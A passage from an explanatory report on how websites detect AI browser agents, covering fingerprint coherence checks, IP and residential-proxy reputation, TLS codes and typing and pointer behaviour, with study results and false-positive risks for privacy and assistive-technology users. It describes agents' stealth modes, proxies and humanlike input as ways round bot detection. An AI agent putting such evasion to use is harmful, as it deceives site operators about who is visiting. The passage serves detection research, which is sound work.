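The researchers also made 300 requests using three browsers with privacy features and two ad-blocking extensions. The rules flagged every request from Tor Browser, which sends traffic through relays in other places, because the network address did not match the time zone. They flagged no requests from Safari or from Chrome with either ad blocker. At the time, these tools protected privacy by blocking trackers, without changing the browser's details.

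The Brave browser deliberately changed the memory, core count and screen resolution it reported, but it chose plausible values, so no single request contained a contradiction. However, it kept its cookies while the memory and core count changed, which broke the rules that check for conflicts over time. DataDome by itself did worse, wrongly flagging 41 per cent of the Brave requests. BotD flagged none from Brave or Tor.

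Venugopalan and colleagues suggest giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA and storing the result in a cookie so they don't have to solve another. That may suit a site deciding whom to admit, but it is less useful to a firm that counts ad impressions after the visits have ended. If such a firm treated every conflict between a browser's reported details as proof of a bot, it would exclude people who saw the ads using Tor.

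### Browsers that limit what sites can read

The Safari result is out of date. Apple first introduced stronger protection against fingerprinting in Safari's private browsing mode. 9to5Mac reports that this mode adds noise to some results and replaces some screen measurements with fixed values. WebKit's *News from WWDC25* (2025) announced that the Safari 26 beta would also stop known fingerprinting scripts from reliably reading screen dimensions and the number of processor cores. PPC Land's *Safari 26 tracking changes to impact marketing measurement* says the protection applies to all browsing by default, though reports differ on this. The protection's effect on a bot detector also depends on whether Safari treats the detector's script as a known fingerprinter.

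Genuine Safari browsers can break coherence rules because of how they report core counts. In *Bump Spoofed Processor Count*, a discussion among Firefox developers, fkilic noted that one Safari privacy setting makes the browser report a random number from 1 to 64. A genuine Mac could therefore report 48 cores and break the rule in the table above. If the number changed between visits while a cookie remained, it would also break a rule for conflicts over time.

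A detector could ignore core counts from Safari, but then a bot claiming to be Safari would escape that test too.

Firefox uses fixed, plausible values for most of these details. According to Mozilla's *Firefox's protection against fingerprinting*, the browser's stricter settings report either 4 or 8 cores and a maximum of 0, 1 or 5 simultaneous touches, whatever the hardware. One participant in the developers' discussion called 41 or 63 cores on a Mac "utter nonsense" and warned that implausible values might trigger bot protection. Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* says the changes in Firefox 145 cut the share of users who looked unique by almost half. Firefox still gives sites the real time zone because calendars and conferencing tools need it, so location checks still work.

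These protections began in private browsing and the strict privacy mode. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) reports that Firefox 151 extends some of them to all users by default, making the available screen size, touch points and canvas results uniform. Plausible fixed values should cause fewer false alarms than random ones, but they remove evidence. For example, a script can't use the core count to recognise a 32-core server if the browser reports eight cores.

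So far this hides few of the agents in published tests, and it mainly affects what a detector can learn about people who use Firefox or Safari. All the local agents that Wang and colleagues tested used browsers built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

### Which agents the check still catches

Coherence checks still work on agents whose developers have altered the browser's details. Fayolle and colleagues found, for example, that the open-source tool Crawl4AI put an old browser version in its User-Agent header while a separate JavaScript interface gave the real one. Its stealth mode, a setting meant to hide automation, introduced further contradictions and made the tool easier to detect.

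Skyvern also overrides what its browser reports. On a Mac where other agents reported a resolution of 1440 by 900 and Los Angeles time, Skyvern reported 1920 by 1080 and New York time. Wang and colleagues saw the same altered values on Linux, so the values probably come from Skyvern's configuration. They didn't test the FP-Inconsistent rules, but a New York clock would conflict with a Californian network address. Skyvern would pass the location check for a user in New York.

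For cloud agents, it is important to distinguish unusual details from contradictory ones. Manus, a cloud agent from Meta, usually reported a Linux machine with six cores, ten touch points and no installed fonts. Few people own such a computer, but those details don't clearly contradict each other. Even if no coherence rule flagged that profile, a list of known agents could include it.

ChatGPT Agent leaves stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes reported Linux and sometimes a Mac, but either way it reported 13 cores and Calibri as its only font. When it reported a Mac, it still pasted text with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V. Fayolle and colleagues found that it kept cookies between sessions, so a switch from Linux to Mac could also break the rule against changing platforms. However, ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, so a site can identify it without any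 of these checks.

A developer could remove many of these conflicts by no longer overriding the browser's details, but a better language model wouldn't remove them. Venugopalan and colleagues argue that disguising a browser convincingly will remain difficult, because its details depend on each other in many subtle ways and a detector needs to find only one impossible pair. They suggest collecting more details, including physical traits of the hardware that software can't easily change. They acknowledge that this would also make people easier to track, which Firefox and Safari are trying to prevent.

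An agent running on its user's own machine may not need a disguise. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use reported the real details of the computer they were running on. Comet mostly did too, but its fonts differed. The first three produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac, which is one reason a classifier using only browser details often confused them.

None of those fingerprints matched a human volunteer's, but the volunteers had used their own computers. Wang and colleagues warn that matches could occur in practice. An agent working in its user's everyday browser can produce visits with exactly the same details as the user's own, so any coherence rule that flagged the agent would flag the user too.

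## Checking devices and networks across many visits

A site can compare a visit with others even when nothing looks wrong with that visit alone. Device consistency means that a visitor's device and network stay believable from one visit to the next, and that separate visitors don't look suspiciously alike.

Consistency can fail in two ways. One supposed visitor may keep changing device, as when a shop receives the same cookie from a Windows laptop in the morning and a Mac at lunchtime. Or many supposed visitors may share one device, as when a shop gains 400 new customers in a week who have new cookies and addresses in different towns, but all use a 32-core Linux computer with the same fonts.

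A site can find visitors who change device by grouping its records by cookie or account and counting the fingerprints in each group. The FP-Inconsistent rules for conflicts over time used a similar method. The site can find visitors who share a device by grouping its records by fingerprint and counting the cookies, accounts or addresses. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Him of Many Faces*, describe a simple version that blocks a client once too many requests arrive with one fingerprint, but they note that adversaries can respond by changing the fingerprint. A bot that does this while keeping a cookie or login looks like a visitor who keeps changing device, so it helps to run both checks.

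### How much real browsers change

Ordinary people's devices change too, because browsers update themselves and owners alter settings or plug in a larger screen. *FP-STALKER*, a paper on following browsers over time, found that fingerprints often change within hours or days. *Browser Fingerprinting* (2019), a survey, reports that 45.52 per cent of the fingerprints in that study had changed in at least one detail after a day, while some devices went weeks without a change. *SoK* (2025), a later survey of web tracking, reports that 80 per cent change within ten days. If a site treated every changed fingerprint as a new device, most of its regular readers would fail the check within a fortnight.

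Sites can allow for this by measuring how much of a fingerprint has stayed the same. *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (2020) defines stability as the average similarity between consecutive fingerprints of the same browser, taken a given time apart. A simple measure of similarity is the share of details that have the same value in both fingerprints. If a script records 30 details and an update changes two of them, the similarity is 28/30, or about 0.93, but a site that required an exact match would treat the browser as a different device.

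With partial matching, the FP-Stalker algorithm could follow a device for 51.8 days on average when it collected a fingerprint every three days. It followed 26 per cent of devices for more than 100 days. However, *Who Touched My Browser Fingerprint?* (Li and Cao, 2020) found that a state-of-the-art tool was slow and inaccurate on a real website with millions of fingerprints. Matching is probably harder with a larger audience because more people own devices that differ in only one or two details.

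Which details change also matters. A newer browser version fits an update, and a new screen size may mean that someone has connected a monitor, but a new processor type is much harder to explain. Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025) explain in *Rethinking Fingerprinting* that cookies and IP addresses are also fragile identifiers, because people delete cookies and internet providers reassign addresses. Someone who clears her cookies every week will look like a series of new visitors who share a laptop.

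### Shared addresses and borrowed ones

An IP address's reputation reflects the past behaviour of everyone who has used it. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that internet providers often put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address, because the older addressing system, IPv4, has only 4.3 billion addresses. Providers do this most in mobile networks and in regions that came online late, including much of Africa.

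Giotsas and Fayed work at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, so they could compare these shared addresses with others. Cloudflare's detector labelled a median of 4.8 per cent of requests from shared addresses as bots, compared with 4.7 per cent for the rest. Yet Cloudflare's customers limited the rate of requests from shared addresses three times as often, probably because a limit per address counts requests from a thousand people as if they came from one.

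A better check is to look at how varied the traffic from an address is. Thousands of phone customers sharing an address use many kinds of client and visit unrelated sites, whereas a server running a scanner can send as many requests with little variety. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier partly on such differences. It sorted addresses into those shared by a provider's customers, those belonging to VPNs and proxies, and those with a single subscriber, and was right 98 per cent of the time. A single website receives much less of each address's traffic, so its operator would struggle to do the same.

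Company networks cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. Staff on the same company VPN may share one address. Cloudflare also warns that several people in an apartment building who open the same site at once can look much like a bot.

Programs can also visit a site through a household's IP address. *Explaining residential proxy* (Rijo, 2026) defines a residential proxy as one that relays a customer's traffic through a device on an ordinary home connection, so the traffic reaches the site from a consumer internet provider's address. The household may not know this is happening. Its own visits can come from the same address, so a site that blocks the proxy may also block the household.

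Reputation lists can't easily keep up with these proxies. *The Invisible Army*, by the security company GreyNoise, analysed 4 billion sessions that the company recorded between November 2025 and February 2026. GreyNoise's sensors saw 78 per cent of the home addresses at most twice, so by the time a list included one, the traffic had usually moved elsewhere. The "home" label can also be unreliable, since 38 per cent of the supposed home connections in a sample GreyNoise checked were really servers or scanners. The data describes attack traffic and may not apply to AI agents.

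Shutting down one proxy network doesn't seem to help much. In January 2026 Google disrupted IPIDEA, a network with 9 to 11 million active proxies a day, according to GreyNoise. Sundvall and Brunsdon, writing for the network security company Infoblox, saw no reduction in the use of such services afterwards. The service that appeared most often in their data is associated with scraping for AI models.

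Some agent providers also use home IP addresses. Fayolle and colleagues used a commercial reputation service to look up the addresses of every agent they tested.

| Visitor | Networks its visits came from | Share of addresses labelled as hosting |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own browsing | 1 | 0% |
| Local agents | 1 | 0% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 1 | 88% |
| Browser Use, cloud version | 35 | 2% |
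| Browser Use, cloud version with stealth on | 3 | 98% |
| Skyvern, cloud version | 34 | 1% |

Browser Use and Skyvern both advertise residential proxies, which explains why their traffic came from more than 30 networks. A filter that relied on data-centre addresses would have caught most of ChatGPT Agent's visits but almost none from Browser Use or Skyvern.

### What the encrypted connection adds

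TLS fingerprints don't depend on the IP address. A scraper that moves to a home connection still uses the same software library, so its Client Hello gives the same code. Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, trained a classifier on about 199,000 records from a public database of JA4 codes, about a quarter of them from bad bots. The classifier was 98.6 per cent accurate, with an F1 score of 0.973.

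That figure may be too high. Jarad and Bıçakcı labelled a record as a bad bot if the field naming its application contained the word "bot", and they list the same field among the classifier's inputs. The classifier could therefore have learned some labels from the field used to assign them, although parts of the JA4 code influenced its decisions most. They rate the method's protection as low or none when a bot drives a real browser, as most AI agents do, because the bot then sends that browser's own Client Hello.

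Some differences remain between agents that use the same kind of browser, but these may come from the computers the agents run on. Kang and colleagues found that Browser Use and Skyvern listed their encryption methods in one order, while AutoGen, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT listed them in another. Chromium sets the order based on whether the processor has built-in support for AES, a common encryption method. The researchers think the split comes from the machines hosting the agents. If so, the same agent could change groups when it moved to a different computer.

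TLS was the weakest of the four layers in Kang and colleagues' tests, with an F1 score of 0.744. The classifier never identified Gemini correctly from TLS because Gemini's connections looked almost exactly like those of Claude and ChatGPT. People scored 0.966, but this result is less impressive because all 30 participants used a laptop belonging to the researchers. When the researchers removed the features most likely to reveal where the traffic came from, the score for people fell to 0.836.

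A change in a visitor's TLS code between visits is poor evidence that the visitor has changed device. One version of Chrome, used by the French researchers themselves, produced three different JA4 codes in 20 connections, partly because the code depends on which transport protocol the browser picks.

A second program appearing in the middle of a visit is more revealing. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, about 13 per cent of Skyvern's connections had a feature suggesting that a separate HTTP client was sending some requests without the browser. Fayolle and colleagues recorded one connection from a Python library by OpenClaw, an open-source agent that normally worked through Chrome. The harness causes such stray requests, and its developer can stop them by sending every request through the browser.

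### Three layers in one experiment

Fayolle and colleagues tested addresses, TLS and browser details on the same visits. They built nine honey sites with different defences and a tenth with none, then sent 12 tools to them between 28 January and 24 February 2026. The tools were six agents, three plain HTTP scrapers and three frameworks for scripted browsers. Most visitors had to submit a form with a code that the page generated anew each time, which proved they had loaded the live page. Some agents got past every defence.

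The researchers kept 1,383 visits and ignored typing and pointer movement to find out how much a site could learn from a single request. They then left out the HTTP scrapers, which had no browser details to compare, and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify the tool or person behind each visit. They used 80 per cent of the data for training and the remaining 20 per cent for testing, and repeated this ten times with different random splits.

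| Evidence the classifier could use | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.596 | 0.540 |
| TLS | 0.454 | 0.415 |
| Browser details | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Address and TLS | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| All three layers | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The classifier had to choose among many labels, so 0.454 is better than it would be in a choice between "agent" and "person". It did far better with address and TLS together than with either alone, because each could separate agents that the other could not. For instance, an address could separate ChatGPT Agent from the tools on the researchers' network, while TLS could separate cloud agents that both used home addresses. With both layers, the classifier identified every cloud agent perfectly, but it still confused the local tools, which shared an address and often a TLS code.

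Cloud agents stood out because their providers repeatedly rent similar machines. All 65 of ChatGPT Agent's recorded connections had the same JA4 code, which no other tool produced. The agent also always reported a screen of 1280 by 960. Skyvern reported 32 processor cores and was the only tool to use Microsoft's Edge browser. Its visits all seemed to come from the same unusual computer, even though their addresses suggested customers on 34 different networks.

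To measure how telling such a value is, Fayolle and colleagues multiplied two probabilities. For a value *v* of some detail and a tool *t*, the score is

V = P(*v* | *t*) × (1 − P(*v* | other tools)).

The first term is the share of the tool's visits that have the value, and the second is high when few other tools' visits have it. ChatGPT Agent's screen size scored 1, the maximum, because the agent always reported it and no other tool did. The 1920 by 1080 screen that Claude for Chrome reported scored 0.370 because many other tools reported it. Local agents generally reported the researchers' eight processor cores and ordinary Chrome browser.

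A classifier can recognise an agent even when the machines it runs on vary. Browser Use's cloud machines reported anything from 2 to 64 cores, yet the classifier confused Browser Use only with its own stealth version. HUMAN Security's *AI Agent Detection* (2026) describes another trace of a standard set-up, a helper extension that was present in every Manus session the company inspected and that a web page could detect.

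### Stealth settings that attract attention

Fayolle and colleagues repeated their tests with the agents' stealth settings on and found that these settings often made agents, including Crawl4AI, easier to detect. The effect was clearest for Browser Use. With stealth on, 98 per cent of its addresses belonged to hosting companies and had a record of abuse, compared with 2 per cent in the normal cloud version. The researchers couldn't tell whether Browser Use had intended this or misconfigured the service.

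One of the oddities in Crawl4AI's stealth mode was a permission value that isn't part of the web standard. The stealth settings didn't disguise either tool's TLS codes. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle, admitted both tools in normal mode and blocked both with stealth on.

This tendency has exceptions. A different anti-detection mode of Crawl4AI got past one set of combined defences that had stopped the normal version. The finding also depends on the quality of the code, and developers can read the paper and correct their errors. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during their four-month study.

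### What the French results can't show

The combined accuracy of 0.993 can't be taken as a rate for catching agents on the open web, because the human baseline was only 40 visits, which the researchers made themselves on two Linux machines with the same kind of processor. Each test contained about eight of these visits. Even if the classifier had mistaken none of the 40 for an agent, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 7 per cent by a standard calculation. That calculation also assumes independent visits by randomly chosen people, which these were not.

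The human baseline also differed from the agents in ways that have little to do with automation. About half of the human visits used Firefox, but none of the agents did. The most distinctive human screen size was 2560 by 1440, whereas the local agents typically reported 1920 by 1080. The researchers may simply have had a larger monitor connected when they browsed. A classifier could use that difference to separate people from agents, but the difference would disappear in a home where both used the same screen.

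The random split makes the test even easier, because an agent's repeated visits are nearly identical and almost every test visit had close copies in the training data. The address layer also included the raw address. The results are good evidence that the agents differed from one another in early 2026, and that a site could recognise each of them again in the same set-up. They are much weaker evidence of how often a detector would mistake a person with an unusual laptop for an agent.

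The evidence on local agents is also mixed. Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish Claude for Chrome, OpenClaw and the local version of Browser Use by their browser details, but Wang and colleagues found that Claude for Chrome and Browser Use produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac. Fayolle's team recorded whether each browser had granted, denied or not yet decided on 13 permissions, such as camera and clipboard access. The results varied between tools, and Browser Use denied most of the permissions. These denials come from how the harness starts the browser, so they would still be visible on a user's own computer, but some cautious people deny permissions too.

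### How long the evidence lasts for cloud agents

A provider can make its agent harder to recognise by renting more varied machines or, as two providers in the French study already do, by buying home internet addresses. A site with a list of known agent machines therefore has to keep testing current versions of the agents. Providers that want sites to recognise their agents have no reason to vary their machines, so a list may work for a long time for those agents.

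The greater difficulty is that some people also browse from virtual machines. A hospital might create remote desktops for 2,000 employees from one template. The desktops may all have the same number of processor cores and the same fonts, and reach the web through one data-centre address. A check for many visitors sharing one device would then flag the entire staff. If nurses also log in to the same website from several ward computers during a shift, each nurse's account will appear to keep switching devices.

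Neither Fayolle and colleagues nor Kang and colleagues included remote desktop users in their human baseline, so the published error rates don't cover this case. A site with customer accounts could check each account's history, since hospital employees will probably have their own addresses, orders and passwords. A firm that measures advertising usually has less information. Under the Media Rating Council's standard, comparing fingerprints across thousands of visits is closer to SIVT detection than to a routine GIVT check, which means many firms don't have to do it.

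People who share a device or own identical ones can look like a single visitor to a site. A library computer serves dozens of people a day, and a school may buy 300 identical laptops. Two strangers with the same phone model and mobile provider can have the same fingerprint and IP address. A shared fingerprint is therefore weak evidence of automation unless something else about the visits is unusual, such as 34 networks all leading to a 32-core machine.

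### How long the evidence lasts for local agents

A local agent's visits usually pass these checks because they come from one device. The address already has the household's reputation. Fayolle and colleagues found that Claude for Chrome sent cookies that had appeared in the researchers' own visits, so a site would have added the agent's activity to an existing human visitor's record.

The local version of Browser Use opened a fresh browser for each task, so a site would see a series of apparent first-time visitors, each with a new cookie but the same computer and network. People who use private browsing windows or delete their cookies look much the same. An agent's developer can avoid this pattern by letting the agent use the user's everyday browser.

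An ordinary change in how a person connects can look more suspicious than an agent. If a woman replaces her laptop and logs in to a shop from a hotel, her device, cookie and IP address all change at once. All three may stay the same when she is at home and asks an assistant in her usual browser to place the order.

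## Measuring typing, scrolling and pointer movement

An AI assistant that places an order in its user's own browser may pass every device and network check. But its keystrokes, scrolls and clicks often have a timing or shape that a person wouldn't produce.

### How a page measures input

Hold latency is the time between pressing a key and releasing it. Inter-key latency is the time from releasing one key to pressing the next. If someone typing "AI" presses A at 0 milliseconds and releases it at 95, then presses I at 215 and releases it at 310, both hold latencies are 95 milliseconds and the inter-key latency is 120. People often press the next key before releasing the last one, which makes the inter-key latency negative.

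The browser also reports changes to the text itself. An input event fires whenever the contents of a field change, so ordinary typing produces about one per character. A change event fires when the visitor leaves a text field after altering it, and a paste event fires when text is pasted. A script can compare these events with the keystrokes to see whether anyone typed the text.

For scrolling, a script groups events that come close together into a burst, then records how far the page moved and how long the burst lasted. If the page goes straight to a new position, the burst has a duration of zero.

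Wang and colleagues define a pointer movement as a run of pointer events that ends with a click or with 250 milliseconds of stillness, which is within the range of human reaction times. One measure of the path is the angle at B formed by three successive positions A, B and C, which is 180 degrees if the path is straight. Another, curvature distance, compares B's distance from the straight line between A and C with the length of that line. Neither measure depends on the screen's resolution.

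A click with only one pointer event before it has no path to measure. The researchers entered −1 for the path measurements of these clicks, so their classifier could learn from whether a path existed as well as from its shape.

### From recognising people to recognising bots

Researchers first used these measurements to tell one person from another. Choudhary and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Pusara and Brodley on using mouse movements to check that the person at a computer was still its authorised user. By 2013, Chu and colleagues were using similar evidence to catch bots on blogs. More recently, researchers have trained detectors on artificial keystrokes and pointer paths to prepare them for bots that imitate people.

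Academics who run studies online now use the same methods, because some participants let a language model answer for them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) suggests recording keystroke timing, backspace use, and pointer speed and pauses, among other things. It warns that newer models already vary their pointer movements slightly.

### Seven agents and 56 students

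In FP-Agent, Wang and colleagues applied these measurements to seven agents. Five ran locally (Atlas, Browser Use, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Skyvern) and two in the cloud (ChatGPT Agent and Manus). Each agent made about 1,000 visits to the honey site, divided equally among three tasks.

One task was to book a flight from San Francisco to New York, using a form with a date picker, drop-down menus and text fields. Another was to search a shop for keyboards under $50 and put the first three in the cart. The last was to read a forum thread about which chatbot people preferred and post a summary. All the agents could complete all the tasks, usually within three minutes, although Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight.

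The human visitors were 56 undergraduates at the researchers' university, who did each task three times on their own computers for extra credit. That should make 504 visits, but the paper reports 546 and doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from each visit, then trained classifiers on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. The classifiers labelled each visit with the agent's name or "human".

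| Evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.8223 |
| Behaviour | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 |

Behaviour separated even Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, whose browser details were identical on the same Mac.

### How the agents typed

Most of the agents either entered text without typing it or typed much faster than any student. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| Visitor | Usual way of entering text | Inter-key latency | Hold latency |
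|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Pastes | None | None |
| Comet | Pastes | None | 3.0 (shortcut on Windows) |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | None | 66.6 |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the field at once | 0.6 (when told to type) | 0.9 (when told to type) |
| Manus | Types | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Browser Use | Types | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Skyvern | Types short texts | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Students | Type | 120.4 | 97.5 |

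Manus held each key for about half as long as the students did, but average hold latency would be a poor test by itself because some people also press keys briefly. The variation in hold latency is more revealing, with a standard deviation of half a millisecond for Manus and 27 milliseconds for the students. The students' inter-key latencies varied even more, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds. The students also often pressed one key before releasing another, which the classifier's features didn't record directly.

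Wang and colleagues could check some of these results against the agents' code. When a text is longer than 20 characters, Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 at once, then types the rest. A long forum post from Skyvern therefore involves far fewer keystrokes than characters.

Browser Use's code sets gaps of 18 milliseconds and holds of 1 millisecond, but the page recorded gaps of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10. The researchers think the browser delayed the events and then processed them in bursts. If so, the timing depends partly on how busy the browser is, and a detector that looked for gaps of exactly 5 milliseconds might miss the same agent on another computer.

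The frequency of deletions was a weak clue. Presses of backspace or delete made up 7 per cent of Manus's keystrokes and 2 per cent of Skyvern's, and the students' rates were similar. Manus pressed delete before it began to fill in a field, probably to clear it. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted all of it and typed another version with the same meaning. A student is more likely to delete a few letters in the middle of a sentence, so where deletions occur may be more useful than how many there are.

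### How they scrolled and clicked

All the agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to the target element, and repeatedly stopped at the same positions in a given task. Wang and colleagues think these agents used the page's code to locate elements. Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down the page in a series of shorter jumps, which suits an agent that has to process each new view before it continues. Browser Use showed a mix of both patterns.

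The students generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents, but ChatGPT Agent exceeded the students on both measures. A rule that treated long scrolls as human would have misclassified ChatGPT Agent as human.

Before each click, the agents produced a single pointer event at the place they were about to click, without moving the pointer across the page to get there. The students produced continuous streams of events with curves and changes of direction.

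In the classifier that used both kinds of evidence, the most important feature was whether a paste event had occurred, followed by the range of angles in the pointer's path. The classifier had to tell eight kinds of visitor apart, and paste events helped it separate the three agents that pasted from the four that didn't. Their high rank therefore doesn't mean that a paste is strong evidence of an agent.

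### The Cloudflare test

Wang and colleagues also put their site behind Cloudflare's free bot management and turned on both of its controls for AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare recognised it because it had identified itself. Cloudflare also refused some requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from the providers' servers, and the local agents, Claude for Chrome and Comet, kept working. It refused some requests from ChatGPT-User too, but ChatGPT Agent still finished its tasks.

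The paper compares this result with FP-Agent's detection of all seven agents. The comparison favors FP-Agent because it had trained on hundreds of visits by each agent to the same website, while Cloudflare's free controls are aimed mainly at AI crawlers and assistants. The researchers also didn't test Cloudflare's paid service.

The result is still a useful warning to anyone relying on the free settings. Fayolle and colleagues got a similar result when they combined Cloudflare's Block AI Bots setting with its free Bot Fight Mode. Together, the two settings stopped the standard version of Crawl4AI and the stealth version of Browser Use, but let the other agents in.

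### New tasks, new people and new agents

FP-Agent's nearly perfect score was measured on visitors doing tasks the classifier had already seen. To see how it handled an unfamiliar task, Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1 from behaviour | F1 from behaviour and browser details |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.800 | 0.932 |
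| Flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |
| Shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |

Behaviour alone did much worse, because many of the features depend on the task. A flight form has more fields to change than a shop's search page, whoever fills it in. The paper doesn't say how many people were mistaken for agents in this test. If most of the errors were cases of one agent being mistaken for another, they would matter little to a site that only needs to tell people from agents.

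The combined scores look much better, but the researchers split the data only by task. The classifier had already seen the same computers, including the students' own, in the other two tasks, so it could recognise a student's laptop by its fonts without having learned how people book flights.

The main test may have a similar flaw. The paper describes a plain 80–20 split and doesn't mention keeping each student's visits together. With nine visits per student, a random split would put about 87 per cent of the students in both the training and test data. Nearly every human visit in the test would come from a student with other visits in the training data.

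This probably inflated the scores that used browser details, since a laptop's details change little between tasks. It may also have helped the behavioural classifier, because people have recognisable typing habits. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference between students and agents, because the students' average inter-key latency was more than ten times that of any agent. The researchers have published their code and data, so others could repeat the test with some students left out of the training data entirely.

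Kang and colleagues tested six agents and 30 people, leaving out one visit of each kind at a time and training on the rest, so each person in the test should have been new to the classifier. The classifier identified every agent and every person correctly from behaviour alone. But with only 30 people, the true false positive rate could still be almost 10 per cent. FP-Agent's test included about 109 human visits, which would put the limit at nearly 3 per cent if the visits were independent, but many came from the same students.

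Both tests were closed-set, and the students are a narrow sample, since most undergraduates are young and practised typists. An older person who types with one finger would be even further from the agents in speed, but people who rarely type or use a mouse could be closer.

Behavioural evidence also takes time to collect. FP-Agent's score based on behaviour stopped improving after about three minutes, by which time a typical agent had finished its task. With browser details included, the score levelled off after about one minute. That is soon enough to intervene before many purchases, but an agent that only reads a page may already have left.

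### Why the French study got more from browser details

Browser details gave Wang and colleagues an F1 score of 0.82, while Fayolle and colleagues got 0.931 from the same kind of evidence.

Much of the difference probably comes from which agents each team chose. When three of the seven agents in FP-Agent shared a fingerprint, the classifier could only pick the most likely label. On the Mac, that label was Atlas, which ran on no other system. The French study had more visitors with unusual set-ups, including several cloud agents. It also included 300 visits by scripted browsers, which can often be identified by a browser setting that reports automation.

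Wang and colleagues used some of the details gathered by FingerprintJS, an open-source script, but not the permissions that the French team recorded. Adding those permissions might distinguish Browser Use from Claude for Chrome on the same Mac.

Neither human sample is enough to establish how well browser details separate people from local agents. The students used computers that no agent had used. The French researchers browsed on the same machines that ran their local agents, which is closer to the difficult case, but they made only 40 visits.

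The results are compatible because browser details identify agents well when the agents run in distinctive set-ups, while behaviour can help when an agent and a person use the same browser on the same computer.

### What would remove these signs

Most of the signs in FP-Agent come from the harness, so they can last until a developer changes it.

Measurements of typing, scrolling and pointer movement show how the input reached the page but reveal little about what chose it. To tell an agent from a conventional script that uses the same software, a site needs other evidence, such as how long the visitor pauses between decisions.

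Choudhary and colleagues found that a detector may need only two such measurements, the rate of pointer events and the variation in how long clicks last. With these, their classifier caught every agent and mistook no other visitor for one, although it sometimes confused people with conventional bots. It also caught agents that replayed recorded human pointer movements through the same automation software.

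This is a strong result for agents that use that software, but the human recordings came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, and the researchers had to reconstruct the clicks. They recorded the agents doing ordinary web tasks instead. Removing the features tied to typing and scrolling made no difference to agent detection, but this doesn't rule out differences caused by the recording methods. The researchers tested only one model, Claude, with one automation framework, and say that agents that send input by other routes would probably need different detectors.

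Other harnesses already behave differently. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the pointer from one click to the next and typed text character by character, with around 40 to 70 key presses. But in FP-Agent, Claude for Chrome normally filled each field all at once, ChatGPT Agent pasted text, and neither moved the pointer between clicks.

Similar names in the two studies can refer to different software. Kang and colleagues used a Claude model with Anthropic's general tool for controlling a computer, whereas Wang and colleagues used the company's browser extension. Even Skyvern, which appears in both studies, produced keystrokes in one and almost none in the other.

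A rule that flagged every visitor without a pointer path would have caught all seven agents in FP-Agent but missed at least three of the six that Kang and colleagues tested. Their classifier still identified those three because it had trained on them and could use other differences in how they moved the pointer and typed. Behavioural detectors can therefore stay useful longer than any single rule, as long as someone keeps retraining them on current agents.

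Developers can also try to make agents' input more like a person's. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on phones can come much closer to human touch behaviour without becoming worse at their tasks.

### People whose input looks automated

Many people regularly enter text without typing it or click without moving a mouse. A web page can then record much the same events for them as for an agent.

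| What a person does | What the page may record | Similar behaviour in FP-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes a delivery address | A paste event and few keystrokes | Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent |
| Lets the browser fill in a form | Fields that change without keystrokes | Claude for Chrome |
| Dictates a message | Whole phrases that arrive at once | Skyvern, in long texts |
| Presses buttons with a keyboard or screen reader | Clicks without a pointer path | All seven agents |
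| Taps a phone screen | A pointer event, press and release in one place | All seven agents |

The last row affects the most people. Phone browsers translate taps into mouse events so that pages designed for a mouse work, and these events look very similar to an agent's click. A detector can usually recognise a real tap from the touch events that come with it, but it needs separate rules for phones.

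A detector that uses data from the whole visit is much less likely to flag people who paste text or use autofill than one that relies on a single field. Someone who lets her browser fill in her address, for example, will probably still scroll unevenly and move the pointer to the "buy" button.

These measurements work less well for someone who can't use a mouse. She may dictate her messages, move between links with the keyboard and use a screen reader that makes the page jump to each new element. Her visit lacks typing, pointer movement and smooth scrolling. Detectors often flag a visitor only when several signals suggest an agent, but here her way of using the computer accounts for all of them.

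An overall error rate can hide this problem. Suppose 1 per cent of a site's visits come from agents and another 1 per cent from people who use dictation or a screen reader. If a detector flags both groups and nobody else, its false positive rate is only about 1 per cent. Yet half of the visits it flags are by people, and it will flag the same people whenever they return. None of the three behavioural studies reports an error rate for users of assistive technology, so they don't show how close a real detector comes to this example.

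A site that gives flagged visitors a further test can reduce the harm by choosing one that doesn't depend on a mouse. Firms that count ad impressions have less evidence, because people reading the news rarely type, and an ad's script often runs in a separate frame, where it can't observe the pointer on the rest of the page.

Under the Media Rating Council's standard, analysing this evidence would generally count as detecting sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT). A firm that tested only for a missing pointer path would exclude some people who had seen the ads.

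### Precursor, a deployed system

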